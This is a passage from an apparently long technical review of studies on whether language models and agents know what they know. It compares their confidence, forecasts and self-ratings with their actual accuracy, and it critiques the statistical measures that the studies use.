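That last point comes from Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), which used the ratio in an earlier version and then dropped it. The study tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions, 5,000 from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each model answered every question at seven temperature settings, which control how randomly it picks its words, for a total of 224,000 answers across the four models. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, rather than asking the models to state it.

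In place of the ratio, Cacioli used a measure from information theory:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

The measure is the reduction in uncertainty about whether an answer is right once the confidence is known, as a fraction of the initial uncertainty. A value of 0.3 means a 30% reduction. The measure doesn't require questions with exactly two possible answers or assume normal distributions.

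The second version of the paper reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence, with no exceptions among the four models. This is the reverse of what the dual-burden account predicts. Cacioli then discovered that the program that marked the answers was faulty. It required an exact or near-exact match with a listed answer, so it often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. A comparison with 1,200 human judgements showed that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The third version of the paper counts any reply that contains a listed answer as correct.

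| Model | TriviaQA accuracy (%), old and corrected | Information in confidence, old and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Base | 42.8, 47.8 | 0.292, 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 42.7, 56.0 | 0.328, 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 54.3, 58.4 | 0.276, 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 60.0, 62.7 | 0.143, 0.151 |

Mistral, the wordiest model, fell from first to third in how informative its confidence was. The rank correlation between accuracy and information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions. Cacioli has withdrawn the claim of an inverse link. The claim was always fragile because four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so chance alone would produce a perfectly inverse order about 4% of the time and a correlation of −0.80 or lower about 17% of the time.

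The grading error made Mistral's confidence look more informative, whereas marking right answers wrong at random would have made it look less informative. The wrongly rejected answers must therefore mostly have had low token probabilities, so the confidence score was partly predicting whether Mistral would reply in a form that the scorer accepted. The grading fault suspected in Ghosh and Panday's results for Kimi K2 would distort measures of overestimation, and Cacioli's case shows that a similar fault can also distort measures of discrimination. In a further check, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected scorer still rejected were right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of up to 2.4.

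Large differences remain in how informative the models' confidence is, and accuracy doesn't predict them. Gemma-2 had the least informative confidence of the four on TriviaQA. If a user keeps only the half of the answers given with the most confidence, Gemma-2's accuracy rises from 62.7% to 80.1%, while Llama-3 Instruct's, which starts lower, rises from 58.4% to 82.8%. All four models had their least informative confidence on science and technology.

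Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered accuracy but barely changed how informative confidence was in three of the four models. In the fourth, Llama-3 Base, confidence became more informative as accuracy fell. This is weak evidence against the dual-burden account because the added mistakes come from random word choice rather than ignorance. When a model happens to pick an unlikely word, that word's low probability reveals the mistake.

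### Does discrimination improve with size?

In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) conclude that small models discriminate between their right and wrong answers about as well as large ones do. They tested five models on free-answer versions of TruthfulQA, MMLU and a set of medical entrance exams. One of the five, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded all the answers, including its own. They scored confidence in nine ways, mostly by asking the model whether an answer was factual and measuring the probability of "yes".

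Their main chart shows the best of the nine methods for each model and test. Picking the best result inflates every figure and can hide differences between models. The full results allow a fairer comparison, with the same method applied to every model. The table below averages over the three tests.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, one yes-or-no question | AUROC, average token probability | AUROC, combined method | AUROC, best of nine |
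|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54 | 0.657 | 0.596 | 0.638 | 0.667 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53 | 0.505 | 0.693 | 0.618 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47 | 0.690 | 0.644 | 0.661 | 0.704 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 35 | 0.683 | 0.627 | 0.699 | 0.709 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 31 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.670 | 0.691 |

(In the combined method, the model picks the best of up to four of its own answers and then judges that answer. The score also takes into account how likely the model thinks it is that none of them is right.)

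These figures vary too much to be called stable. GPT-OSS-120B's AUROC ranges from chance to the best in its column, depending on the method. The chance-level result is suspicious, because the same yes-or-no question worked better when the team applied it to several sampled answers. But no column shows discrimination getting steadily worse as accuracy falls, and the three small models did better than the two large ones under the combined method. Since less accurate models should have lower AUROCs even with perfect insight, this is fairly good evidence against a special deficit in small models on these tests. However, strong models' errors may be harder to spot because these models get the easy questions right. That would lower their AUROCs and could hide a real advantage in self-knowledge.

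Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, reach the opposite conclusion, that larger and more accurate models generally have more reliable confidence. They asked 12 models to state a confidence with each answer on SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (medical exams) and AIME (an American mathematics competition). Their new score, BAS, measures how useful the confidence is to someone who must decide whether to accept an answer or go without one. For an answer with stated confidence $s$, the score is

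$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right}\\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A model loses about 0.2 points for a wrong answer at 50% confidence and 3.6 points for one at 99%. The steep penalty is sensible for uses such as medical advice. But right answers earn points, so an accurate model tends to score well even if its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right.

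Wu and colleagues also report a measure of ranking, the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. To calculate it, researchers sort a model's answers by confidence, work out the error rate among the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and average those error rates. Lower is better. This measure also favours accurate models. If confidence carries no information, the error rate is the same at every cut-off, so AURC simply equals $1-A$, where $A$ is accuracy. A perfect ranking would lower it by $-A\ln A$. The share of the possible improvement that a model achieves is therefore

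$$\frac{(1-A)-\text{AURC}}{-A\ln A}$$

which is 0 for useless confidence and 1 for a perfect ranking. On SimpleQA, Grok-3 had an AURC of 0.65 and GPT-OSS had one of 0.77, so Grok-3 appears to rank its answers better. But Grok-3 got 32.9% right and would have had 0.67 with useless confidence, whereas GPT-OSS got 12.0% right and would have had 0.88. Grok-3 achieved about 6% of the possible improvement and GPT-OSS about 43%.

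Applying this correction to the rounded figures that Wu and colleagues published for all 12 models changes the overall pattern on two of the three tests.

| Test | Range of accuracy (%) | Correlation of accuracy with AURC | Correlation of accuracy with corrected ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 9–33 | −0.92 | 0.04 |
| MedQA | 75–92 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| AIME | 5–85 | −0.98 | 0.83 |

The conflict with Kapikiran and colleagues on general facts and medicine therefore comes mostly from the choice of measure. Once AURC is adjusted for accuracy, stronger models are hardly better than weaker ones at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones.

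On the mathematics problems, by contrast, all six models that solved more than 40% achieved at least 72% of the possible improvement, and all six that solved 30% or fewer achieved 55% or less. This is the clearest sign in these studies that weak models are worse at spotting their mistakes. Kruger and Dunning would expect it here, since checking a calculation takes much the same skill as doing it. But the evidence is thin, because the percentages imply only 60 problems, of which the weakest model solved three. The gap could also reflect how little information weak models have about hard problems, as in the signal-detection table, and the ratio that might settle this isn't available for open answers.

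Several of the models that are better at math also reason at length before answering, which gives them more information for judging their answers. But Liu and colleagues cite work by Sha and others in which longer reasoning raised accuracy while making the models worse at assessing their own answers.

### Judging the question instead of oneself

A model's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones without any self-knowledge, if it tracks which questions are hard for everyone. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 models from seven developers for this. The models answered questions from six benchmarks in general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They also answered yes or no when asked whether they could solve each question, in most cases before trying it.

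The key test compares two models on the same question. If one predicts that it can solve the question and the other predicts that it can't, the first should be more likely to succeed. Moran and Whiting measured this with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau), where 1 means that the more confident model always does better and 0 means that confidence is unrelated to success. The average over all pairs was 0.037 on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. The correlation disappeared when they compared only models of similar overall accuracy.

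A set of school math competition problems seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.072. Most of this came from pairing a model trained to reason with one that was not. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it and reported how it had gone. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because the model is using its ability instead of assessing it. The distinction may not matter to a user, but it matters when comparing weak and strong models, because some models had effectively seen their own answer and others had not.

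For several models, they also compared the model's own confidence, averaged over 20 attempts, with the average yes-or-no answer of all the models. In six of seven cases, the group average predicted the model's success better than its own confidence did. On SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.622 for Claude 3 Haiku's own confidence and 0.750 for the group average. This comparison is less decisive than the pairwise one because averaging over many models cancels out noise that remains in a single model's confidence, so a model could have some private information about its abilities and still predict its own success less well than the group.

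The models' written reasoning may also contain information about correctness that their own judgements don't use. Moran and Whiting trained a simple statistical classifier to predict correctness from the question and from features of the models' written reasoning about their confidence, such as its length and the number of words like "maybe" and "wait". The classifier beat the models' own yes-or-no judgements on three of the six benchmarks, though it had the advantage of learning from graded answers, which the models did not have.

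These results don't completely rule out private self-knowledge. A single yes or no is a coarse measure, and Kadavath and colleagues found that each of two trained models predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's. But a shared sense of difficulty would explain how weak models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as strong models do and still overestimate themselves more. Suppose two models both state 90% confidence on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. The strong model gets 90% and 60% right, and the weak one gets 60% and 30%. Both are more confident, on average, in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but the weak model overestimates its accuracy by 30 points because its confidence is based on the difficulty of the questions, with no adjustment for its lower ability.

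Models also differ in how readily they say yes, and Moran and Whiting found that these tendencies carried over from one benchmark to another. Google's Gemini models were consistently the most confident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* found similar differences between models in numerical ratings. The six models' average confidence ranged from 62% to 88%, while a typical model's ratings had a standard deviation of only 5 to 13 points. The correlation between confidence and correctness within a model ranged from 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 to −0.27 for GPT-4o.

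The negative correlations may not hold for ordinary texts, since the study used only three texts and chose them for styles that were misleading for the writer's age. The 17-year-old's text was the most formal, and a model that reads formality as a sign of age will repeatedly misjudge it, perhaps with high confidence. A model judged each text between 67 and 132 times, but repeating the judgments can't show how it would do on other texts. DeepSeek V4's correlation was about zero because its ratings hardly varied.

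### A steep line that looks like a stronger effect

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, claim that more advanced models show a stronger Dunning-Kruger effect. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no reasoning questions from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and asked five models for an answer and a confidence level. People recruited online answered questions from a subset of 2,000.

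By the usual definition, the result is the familiar one. GPT-3.5 was the least accurate model and overestimated itself by 59 points, and o1 was the most accurate and overestimated itself by 22. Average confidence was between 94% and 95% for four of the five models. (GPT-3.5's accuracy of 35% is itself odd, as guessing would have given about 50%. It must have been systematically wrong about something, or the marking was.)

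The claim of a stronger effect rests on a different calculation. Sun and colleagues fitted a line that predicts whether an answer is right from the confidence stated in it. For GPT-4o, the slope was 2.57, so accuracy fell by about 26 points when confidence fell by 10. The line predicts 80% accuracy at 100% confidence, an overestimate of 20 points, and 54% accuracy at 90% confidence, an overestimate of 36. For people, the slope was 0.52. Sun and colleagues argue that models get worse at judging the limits of their knowledge as they become less certain, and that this decline is greatest in the better models.

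This slope runs in the opposite direction from the confidence slope, which predicts confidence from accuracy. Let $r$ be the correlation between confidence and correctness over single answers, and let $s_C$ and $s_Y$ be their standard deviations. Then

$$\text{slope of correctness on confidence} = r\,\frac{s_Y}{s_C}, \qquad \text{slope of confidence on correctness} = r\,\frac{s_C}{s_Y}$$

Correctness is either 0 or 1, so the second slope is $c_R - c_W$, the gap between average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. The first slope has the spread of confidence in its denominator, so it can be steep because confidence is a good guide to correctness, because confidence hardly varies, or both.

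If a model states 95% confidence in every right answer and 90% in every wrong one, accuracy falls from 100% to zero over five points of confidence, a slope of 20. The model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly, so its AUROC is 1, but on Sun and colleagues' reading the slope would indicate an extreme Dunning-Kruger effect. A model whose confidence was unrelated to correctness would have a slope of zero, and so would seem to show the weakest effect.

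The published correlations and standard deviations show how much of this applies to the real models. The last column of the table, the spread and the gap for people all follow from them.

| | Accuracy (%) | Spread of confidence (standard deviation, points) | Slope of correctness on confidence | Correlation | Gap between right and wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 4.5 | 1.36 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
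| Llama 3.2 3B | 61 | 7.5 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 10.2 | 1.46 | 0.28 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 5.3 | 2.57 | 0.27 | 3.0 |
| o1 | 73 | 4.4 | 2.77 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| People | 66 | about 20 | 0.52 | 0.22 | about 10 |

GPT-4o's confidence was slightly more closely related to correctness than people's was. Its slope was five times as steep as theirs mainly because its ratings varied only about a quarter as much. Of the five models, Llama 3.2 and GPT-3.5 had the lowest slopes and the least informative confidence. So a steeper slope among these models is, if anything, a sign of better discrimination, though within a narrow part of the scale. The table gives some support to the dual-burden account, since the least accurate model has one of the lowest correlations. But the two Llama models differ by only two points in accuracy, and one's correlation is three times the other's.

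Psychologists found the same reversal decades ago. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) set out to reconcile two seemingly contradictory bodies of research. Researchers who averaged people's judgements at each level of objective probability found the judgements too cautious. Those who checked how often people were right at each level of stated confidence found overconfidence. Random error in the judgements can produce both results from the same data.

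Suppose a person has an 80% chance of being right on each question in one half of a set and a 60% chance on each question in the other half. The person knows which questions are which, but mistakenly states the wrong number for a quarter of the questions in each half. On the 80% questions, average stated confidence is 75%, which looks like underconfidence. But only 75% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, which looks like overconfidence. At 60%, both results are reversed. The person has no bias in either direction. The results seem to conflict only because the researcher groups the answers by actual chance of being right in one case and by stated confidence in the other.

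People in Sun and colleagues' experiment were right 81% of the time when they claimed to be certain and 54% of the time when they claimed an even chance. Random error in their ratings is a simpler explanation, because it would flatten the line of accuracy against confidence in this way. The flat slope therefore doesn't show that people know the limits of their knowledge better when they are unsure. Random error can't explain the slopes above 1 in four of the five models, because it never makes the line steeper. Those slopes reflect a real fault in how the models use the confidence scale.

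Harvey (1997) objected that people who use random error to explain away overconfidence define the word differently from the psychologists who had set out to explain it. The objection also applies here, because regrouping the answers changes the slope but not the averages, and GPT-4o's average confidence of 94% was still about 30 points above its accuracy.

A second experiment by Sun and colleagues shows why the narrow range matters to users. Participants answered a question, saw the answer of one of the three most accurate models, and could then revise their own. When the models' confidence was above 90%, they were right nearly 80% of the time. When it was lower, they were right only about half the time. Confidence therefore helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but a person who sees "85%" has no reason to suspect that the answer is so unreliable. Participants who saw answers with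 confidence between 80% and 90% became no more accurate, while their overconfidence rose by 13 points if they saw only the answer and by 16 if they also saw the model's confidence.

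## Agents' forecasts of their own success, and models' ratings of themselves against other models

Kruger and Dunning asked students how many questions they had got right and where they stood among their peers. A model's confidence in a single answer is not quite equivalent to either estimate. Some newer studies come closer by asking models to estimate their chance of finishing a long task or their accuracy in a whole subject, or to score their own work and that of other models.

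### Forecasts before and during a task

Much of this research is about agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results. Barkan and colleagues first used simpler tasks, the 1,140 short Python problems described earlier. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested overestimated its success rate, though most models' forecasts separated successes from failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better on either measure. In the Claude family, however, overestimation fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve as well. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

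In a second experiment, models acted as contractors. A correct program earned a dollar, a wrong one cost a dollar, and the model could decline the job. Each model saw nine contracts in a row, with its earlier results still in view, and the team ran 512 sequences. Half the tasks came from 271 that every model had solved, and half from 193 that none had. Each model could therefore do half of them, so any difference in overestimation between models must come from their forecasts and not from subtracting accuracy.

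Every model still forecast more than 50% success on the ninth contract. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more over time anyway, while GPT-4.1 kept forecasting as before and roughly broke even. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered. Its AUROC had not improved, so it was no better at telling which tasks it could do. It earned more because it had become more selective and its forecasts already ranked the tasks well enough for selectivity to help. The models' decisions were close to rational given the probabilities they stated, which suggests that the forecasts informed those decisions.

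More capable models tended to learn more from failure, although Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. This is some evidence of a link between skill and self-correction. But because all the models could do the same tasks, a general sense of which tasks are hard would have been enough.

The third experiment used 499 real software faults from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Ten models could make up to 70 tool calls on each fault and gave a new forecast after every call. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, was the only model whose overestimation fell substantially, which fits poorly with the dual-burden account. Only four of the ten separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than at the start, and reasoning models had no advantage.

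*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent built on the same model made each estimate before the work began, partway through, or after seeing the finished code.

| Model | Success rate (%) | Forecast before starting (%) | Three quarters through (%) | After seeing the finished code (%) |
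|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 47 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 17 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 67 | 77 |

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded least often and forecast the most success. Across just these three models, the slope of forecasts on success is about −2 before starting, far beyond what subtraction can produce, and about −0.1 after the work. The −2 comes almost entirely from Gemini's 99% forecast, and Gemini models have stated unusually high confidence in other studies, including some where they were among the most accurate. With 100 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of four or five points, so even the order of the three models is uncertain.

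The middle of the task is more informative. Confidence fell as the work went on, but by nearly the same amount for tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Claude Opus 4.5 went from overestimating its success by 31 points a quarter of the way through to underestimating it by 10 at three quarters, while its AUROC slipped from 0.62 to 0.52. Its overestimation disappeared without any gain in insight. (In Barkan's experiment, the Claude models became more confident as they worked. Those models were judging their own work in progress, on easier tasks, which may account for the difference.)

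### Higher forecasts or fewer successes?

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compares weak and strong agents more directly. The tasks require typing commands into a computer's terminal, for example to configure a server or repair a program. The models include GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion, and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with extra training for terminal work. Each model forecast its success five times from the task description alone, and the team averaged the forecasts. The model then attempted every task 32 times, so luck should have little effect on the success rates.

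All three agents overestimated their own success, and the weakest overestimated it the most. The paper reports each agent's success rate and its overestimation, which add up to its average forecast.

| Benchmark | Model | Success rate (%) | Average forecast (%) | Overestimation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite (100 tasks) | GLM-5.2 | 72.8 | 86 | 13 |
| | Tmax-9B | 55.1 | 77 | 22 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0 | 80 | 38 |
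| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | GLM-5.2 | 62.3 | 77 | 15 |
| | Tmax-9B | 31.5 | 56 | 24 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6 | 63 | 41 |

The small models overestimated their success more than the large one did, mostly because they succeeded less often but forecast only a little less success. Across the three models, each 10-percentage-point drop in success went with a drop in forecasts of about 2 points on TBLite and 4 points on the harder benchmark.

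The two small models are an exception. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded less often than Tmax-9B on both benchmarks but forecast more success, by three points on one and seven on the other. Subtracting success rates from forecasts can't produce this pattern, because the forecasts themselves differ. But this is only one pair of models, and the extra training that made Tmax-9B better at terminal work may have separately lowered its forecasts.

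When the benchmark changed, each model's average forecast fell almost as much as its success rate. GLM-5.2's success rate fell by 10.5 points and its average forecast by about 8.5. The falls were about 24 and 22 points for Tmax, and about 20 and 17 for Qwen. Forecasts thus fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points for each point of lost success. These slopes are much steeper than the slopes between models and far above the 0.27 of the chat models on LifeEval. So the small models detected from the descriptions that the second set was harder, but their forecasts were too high by a roughly constant amount, as if made for a more capable agent.

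On a task involving authentication over a web connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen in none. Their forecasts differed on another task, where Qwen forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times.

The figures for GLM-5.2 are somewhat uncertain. An appendix reports a 79.7% success rate on TBLite over three trials with the same agent software, seven points above the main result. If the model's forecast was 86%, the higher success rate would halve its overestimation and sharpen the contrast with the small models.

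Suvarna and colleagues also report that GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21 on TBLite, against about 0.30 for Tmax and 0.40 for Qwen. Most of that difference comes from the same overestimation. Subtracting the square of each model's average error leaves about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26. A forecaster who gave each model's true overall success rate for every task would score 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. So even with the average error removed, none of the three models' forecasts did much better than a constant.

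Another test resembles Kruger and Dunning's follow-up, in which students graded one another's grammar tests. All three models read and scored the same 32 attempts by Qwen at each task, and the team checked whether each model's top-scoring attempt had worked. On TBLite, picking at random would succeed 42% of the time, and perfect judgement would succeed 85% of the time. GLM-5.2 closed 53% of the gap between these rates, Tmax 31% and Qwen 28%. The order was the same for attempts by the other two models and on the harder benchmark.

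This is better evidence for the dual burden than the forecasts are, because the models judged identical work and their own success rates don't enter the calculation. But Tmax was hardly better at judging than Qwen, even though its success rate on TBLite was 13 points higher, so the training that improved its performance did little to improve its judgement. Size, or some other difference between GLM-5.2 and these two smaller models, may matter more than skill at the task.

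A model's forecast of its own success may contain little information specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how they would do under different conditions, including on different subjects of a knowledge test. When models were shown the exact questions, their predictions of their own accuracy by subject had an average correlation of 0.43 with their results. When they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.40. The average of the *other* models' predictions about themselves had a higher correlation with a model's results, 0.62, partly because averaging removes noise. Models also had little to know about themselves that didn't apply to the others, since nearly all of them found the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy across subjects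 was specific to a model. A weak model that forecasts for AI agents in general will overestimate itself, and a strong one may underestimate itself, even if both describe the average agent correctly.

### Estimating one's own accuracy in a subject

That prediction roughly fits the results of *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 18 models to estimate their accuracy in 20 subjects from MMLU, the exam benchmark, without showing them any record of their results. Seven of the eight models with accuracy below 85% overestimated their accuracy on average, and all ten above 88% underestimated theirs. The table shows some of these models, with the average self-estimate calculated from accuracy and average error.

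| Model | Accuracy (%) | Self-estimate (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.6 | 62 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.7 | 55 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6 | 86 | +25.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0 | 80 | +5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8 | 87 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4 | 68 | −22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.6 | 87 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8 | 25 | −68.2 |
| GLM-5 | 95.8 | 92 | −3.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 94.2 | 57 | −37.4 |

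Across all 18 models, the error in self-estimates correlates with accuracy at −0.61, which is a Dunning-Kruger pattern. The self-estimates correlate with accuracy at only 0.09, with a slope of about 0.1. Leaving out DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which rated itself at the level of random guessing among four options, raises the slope to about 0.26. As in Kruger and Dunning's logic test, strong and weak performers gave similar estimates despite very different results. The ceiling on accuracy adds to the asymmetry, but it doesn't explain why some models with more than 90% accuracy underestimated themselves by 20 points or more and others by only three.

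Self-estimates differ so much between neighbouring versions from one developer that skill can't be the main cause. GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 had nearly the same accuracy, but their self-estimates were 36 points apart. All three Claude models in the study underestimated themselves, by 15 to 23 points.

Yin and colleagues also measured how accurately models estimated their relative strengths across subjects, after removing each model's average error. Weak models had typical errors of around 25 points per subject, compared with around 8 for the strongest. This difference may be mostly noise rather than a lack of insight. Each session spread 50 questions over 20 subjects, so the measured accuracy in a subject often rested on two or three answers. With three answers per subject, a model that correctly estimated a 60% chance of answering correctly in every subject would still be off by 23 points on average,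 and one that correctly estimated a 95% chance would be off by about nine. The published errors are close to those figures.

The study mainly tested whether models can learn how accurate they are from unreliable feedback. After each answer, a simulated user confirmed it, corrected it or said nothing useful. The user was reliable in only three subjects and sometimes accepted wrong answers in the others. The models then read the record of these exchanges and estimated their accuracy again. For 15 of the 18 models, the new estimates were further from their true accuracy than those they had given without the record. Missing feedback caused much of this decline. When the team estimated accuracy by simply counting positive feedback, filling in missing labels helped more than correcting existing ones.

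Even with perfect feedback, weaker models may misjudge their own accuracy because they tally results poorly. Yin and colleagues gave three models the same 398 scored questions with correct labels. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered their accuracy in each subject to within about one point on average, while Qwen2.5-7B was off by more than 16. When the team supplied the finished percentages, all three repeated them exactly. Qwen had trouble tallying a long list, which people would not usually call a lack of self-awareness in a human student.

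### Scores against a consensus of peers

A study from Visa Research makes the boldest claim about models comparing themselves with each other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, had five models explain which types of merchant carry a high risk of fraud and disputed payments. Each model then scored all five explanations out of ten, including its own, ten times over. The team measured self-promotion as a model's score for its own work minus the average score from the other four:

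$$\text{bias}_i = S_i - P_i$$

The peer averages below follow from the published self-scores and biases.

| Model | Own score ($S$) | Average from peers ($P$) | Bias | Average from 26 human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 9.08 | 9.39 | −0.31 | 8.88 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | 9.13 | −0.33 | 8.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | 8.57 | +0.77 | 8.20 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | 8.37 | +0.71 | 8.05 |
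| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | 8.31 | +0.21 | 7.73 |

Wang and colleagues see an analogue of the Dunning-Kruger effect, with weaker models promoting themselves and stronger ones showing something like imposter syndrome. But the peer average both identifies the strong models and serves as the standard for their self-scores, which is double-dipping again. Suppose the peer average is true quality plus an error, $P = Q + e$, because four particular judges happen to like or dislike a certain style. Suppose also that every model scores its own work perfectly, up to a constant. Then the slope of bias on the peer average is

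$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(S-P,\,P)}{\operatorname{var}(P)} = -\,\frac{\operatorname{var}(e)}{\operatorname{var}(Q)+\operatorname{var}(e)}$$

A model would appear to underrate itself if its peers' ratings favored its style, and to overrate itself if they didn't. Running each judge ten times doesn't reduce this bias, because the judge's preference for certain styles is the same in every run.

Leaving a model's own score out of its peer average, which the team did to avoid circularity, creates a second problem. Imagine five equally good explanations and five judges who differ only in leniency, with judge $i$ adding $L_i$ to every score. Writing $\bar L$ for the average leniency,

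$$P_i = Q + \bar L - \tfrac14\,(L_i-\bar L), \qquad S_i - P_i = \tfrac54\,(L_i-\bar L)$$

The most lenient judge gets the lowest peer average, because its generous scores raise every other judge's average but not its own. It also gets the highest bias. The correlation between peer average and bias is exactly −1, even though all the explanations are equally good and no judge scores its own explanation higher than the others.

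This second effect is real but small here. The biases span 1.1 points, so differences in leniency alone would spread the peer averages over about 0.2 points, but those averages span 1.1. Pure noise in the judges' taste doesn't fully explain the spread either, since human experts who didn't know which model had written what put the five in the same order. The familiar flat line remains. Self-scores rose only about 0.1 points for each point of peer average, so models gave themselves similar marks however their peers rated them. Sonar, which came last with both peers and experts, also gave itself the lowest mark.

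Psychologists addressed this problem by using an independent ranking. Ranking the models by the experts' scores instead of their peers' still gives a correlation of −0.72 with bias. Wang and colleagues also checked each model's risk levels against four years of payment data, and ranking the models by that result gives a correlation of about −0.05. The second ranking uses only 15 merchant types per model, so noise may hide a real relationship. With five models, a correlation would need to exceed 0.88 in magnitude to reach the usual level of significance, so neither result is conclusive.

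Whether the strong models underrate themselves also depends on whose ratings are used for comparison. GPT-5.1's rating of itself almost exactly matched the human experts' rating, and Claude's was 0.20 higher than theirs. Both models were strict raters in general. Claude rated GPT-5.1 0.33 below GPT-5.1's peer average, about as far as it rated itself below its own. Hiding the names reduced the biases by about a quarter on average and reversed none of them, which fits a difference in general strictness better than a bias specific to a model's own work.

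Kaddour and colleagues found what looks like the opposite pattern with code. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own finished code a 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT did succeed more often, so both models ranked the two correctly, even though the stronger model seemed biased toward its own code and the weaker one toward the other model's. The comparison used only 25 pieces of work.

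### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

The psychologist Don Moore distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence that these studies often conflate: overestimation, overplacement (overrating one's standing among others), and overprecision (being too sure that a belief is accurate). Someone who is certain they got exactly 12 out of 20 questions right, but got 15, has underestimated their score and is still overprecise.

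Confidence in a single answer can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure that an answer is right also means overestimating one's score on that question. Separating them requires an estimate of the score over many questions, with a range around it. Most research on models therefore measures a mixture of the two, and little of it measures overplacement. Even the merchant study compares a model's rating of itself with ratings from other judges, whereas a test of overplacement would compare where a model ranks itself among other models with its actual rank.

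The distinction matters because hard tasks lead people to overrate their scores but underrate their standing, as in the experiments described earlier. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, attribute both errors to people knowing their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. Suppose everyone expects 60% on a quiz and everyone gets 40%. A person who notices some of the difficulty might guess 50% for themselves and 55% for the others. They would then overestimate their own score by ten points and place themselves five points below the others, even though everyone scored the same. A model that overestimates its score on a hard benchmark may likewise rank itself too low among models.

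*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measured overplacement in models by having them answer as an expert, a layman or a random person. This method compares one model's impressions of different people rather than one model with another.

People seem to have a general tendency to be overconfident. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) found that individual differences in all three forms of overconfidence share a common core that is stable over time. Models' tendencies toward high or low confidence, which persist across benchmarks, look similar, but so far the evidence for them is mainly about overestimation.

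Few studies directly compare models with people. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study, led by Trent Cash, in which people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after tasks such as answering trivia questions and identifying drawings. The two groups performed about equally well and both overestimated their scores beforehand, but only the people adjusted their estimates afterwards. In Cash's illustration, someone who expected to get 18 right and got 15 would typically guess about 16 after the task.

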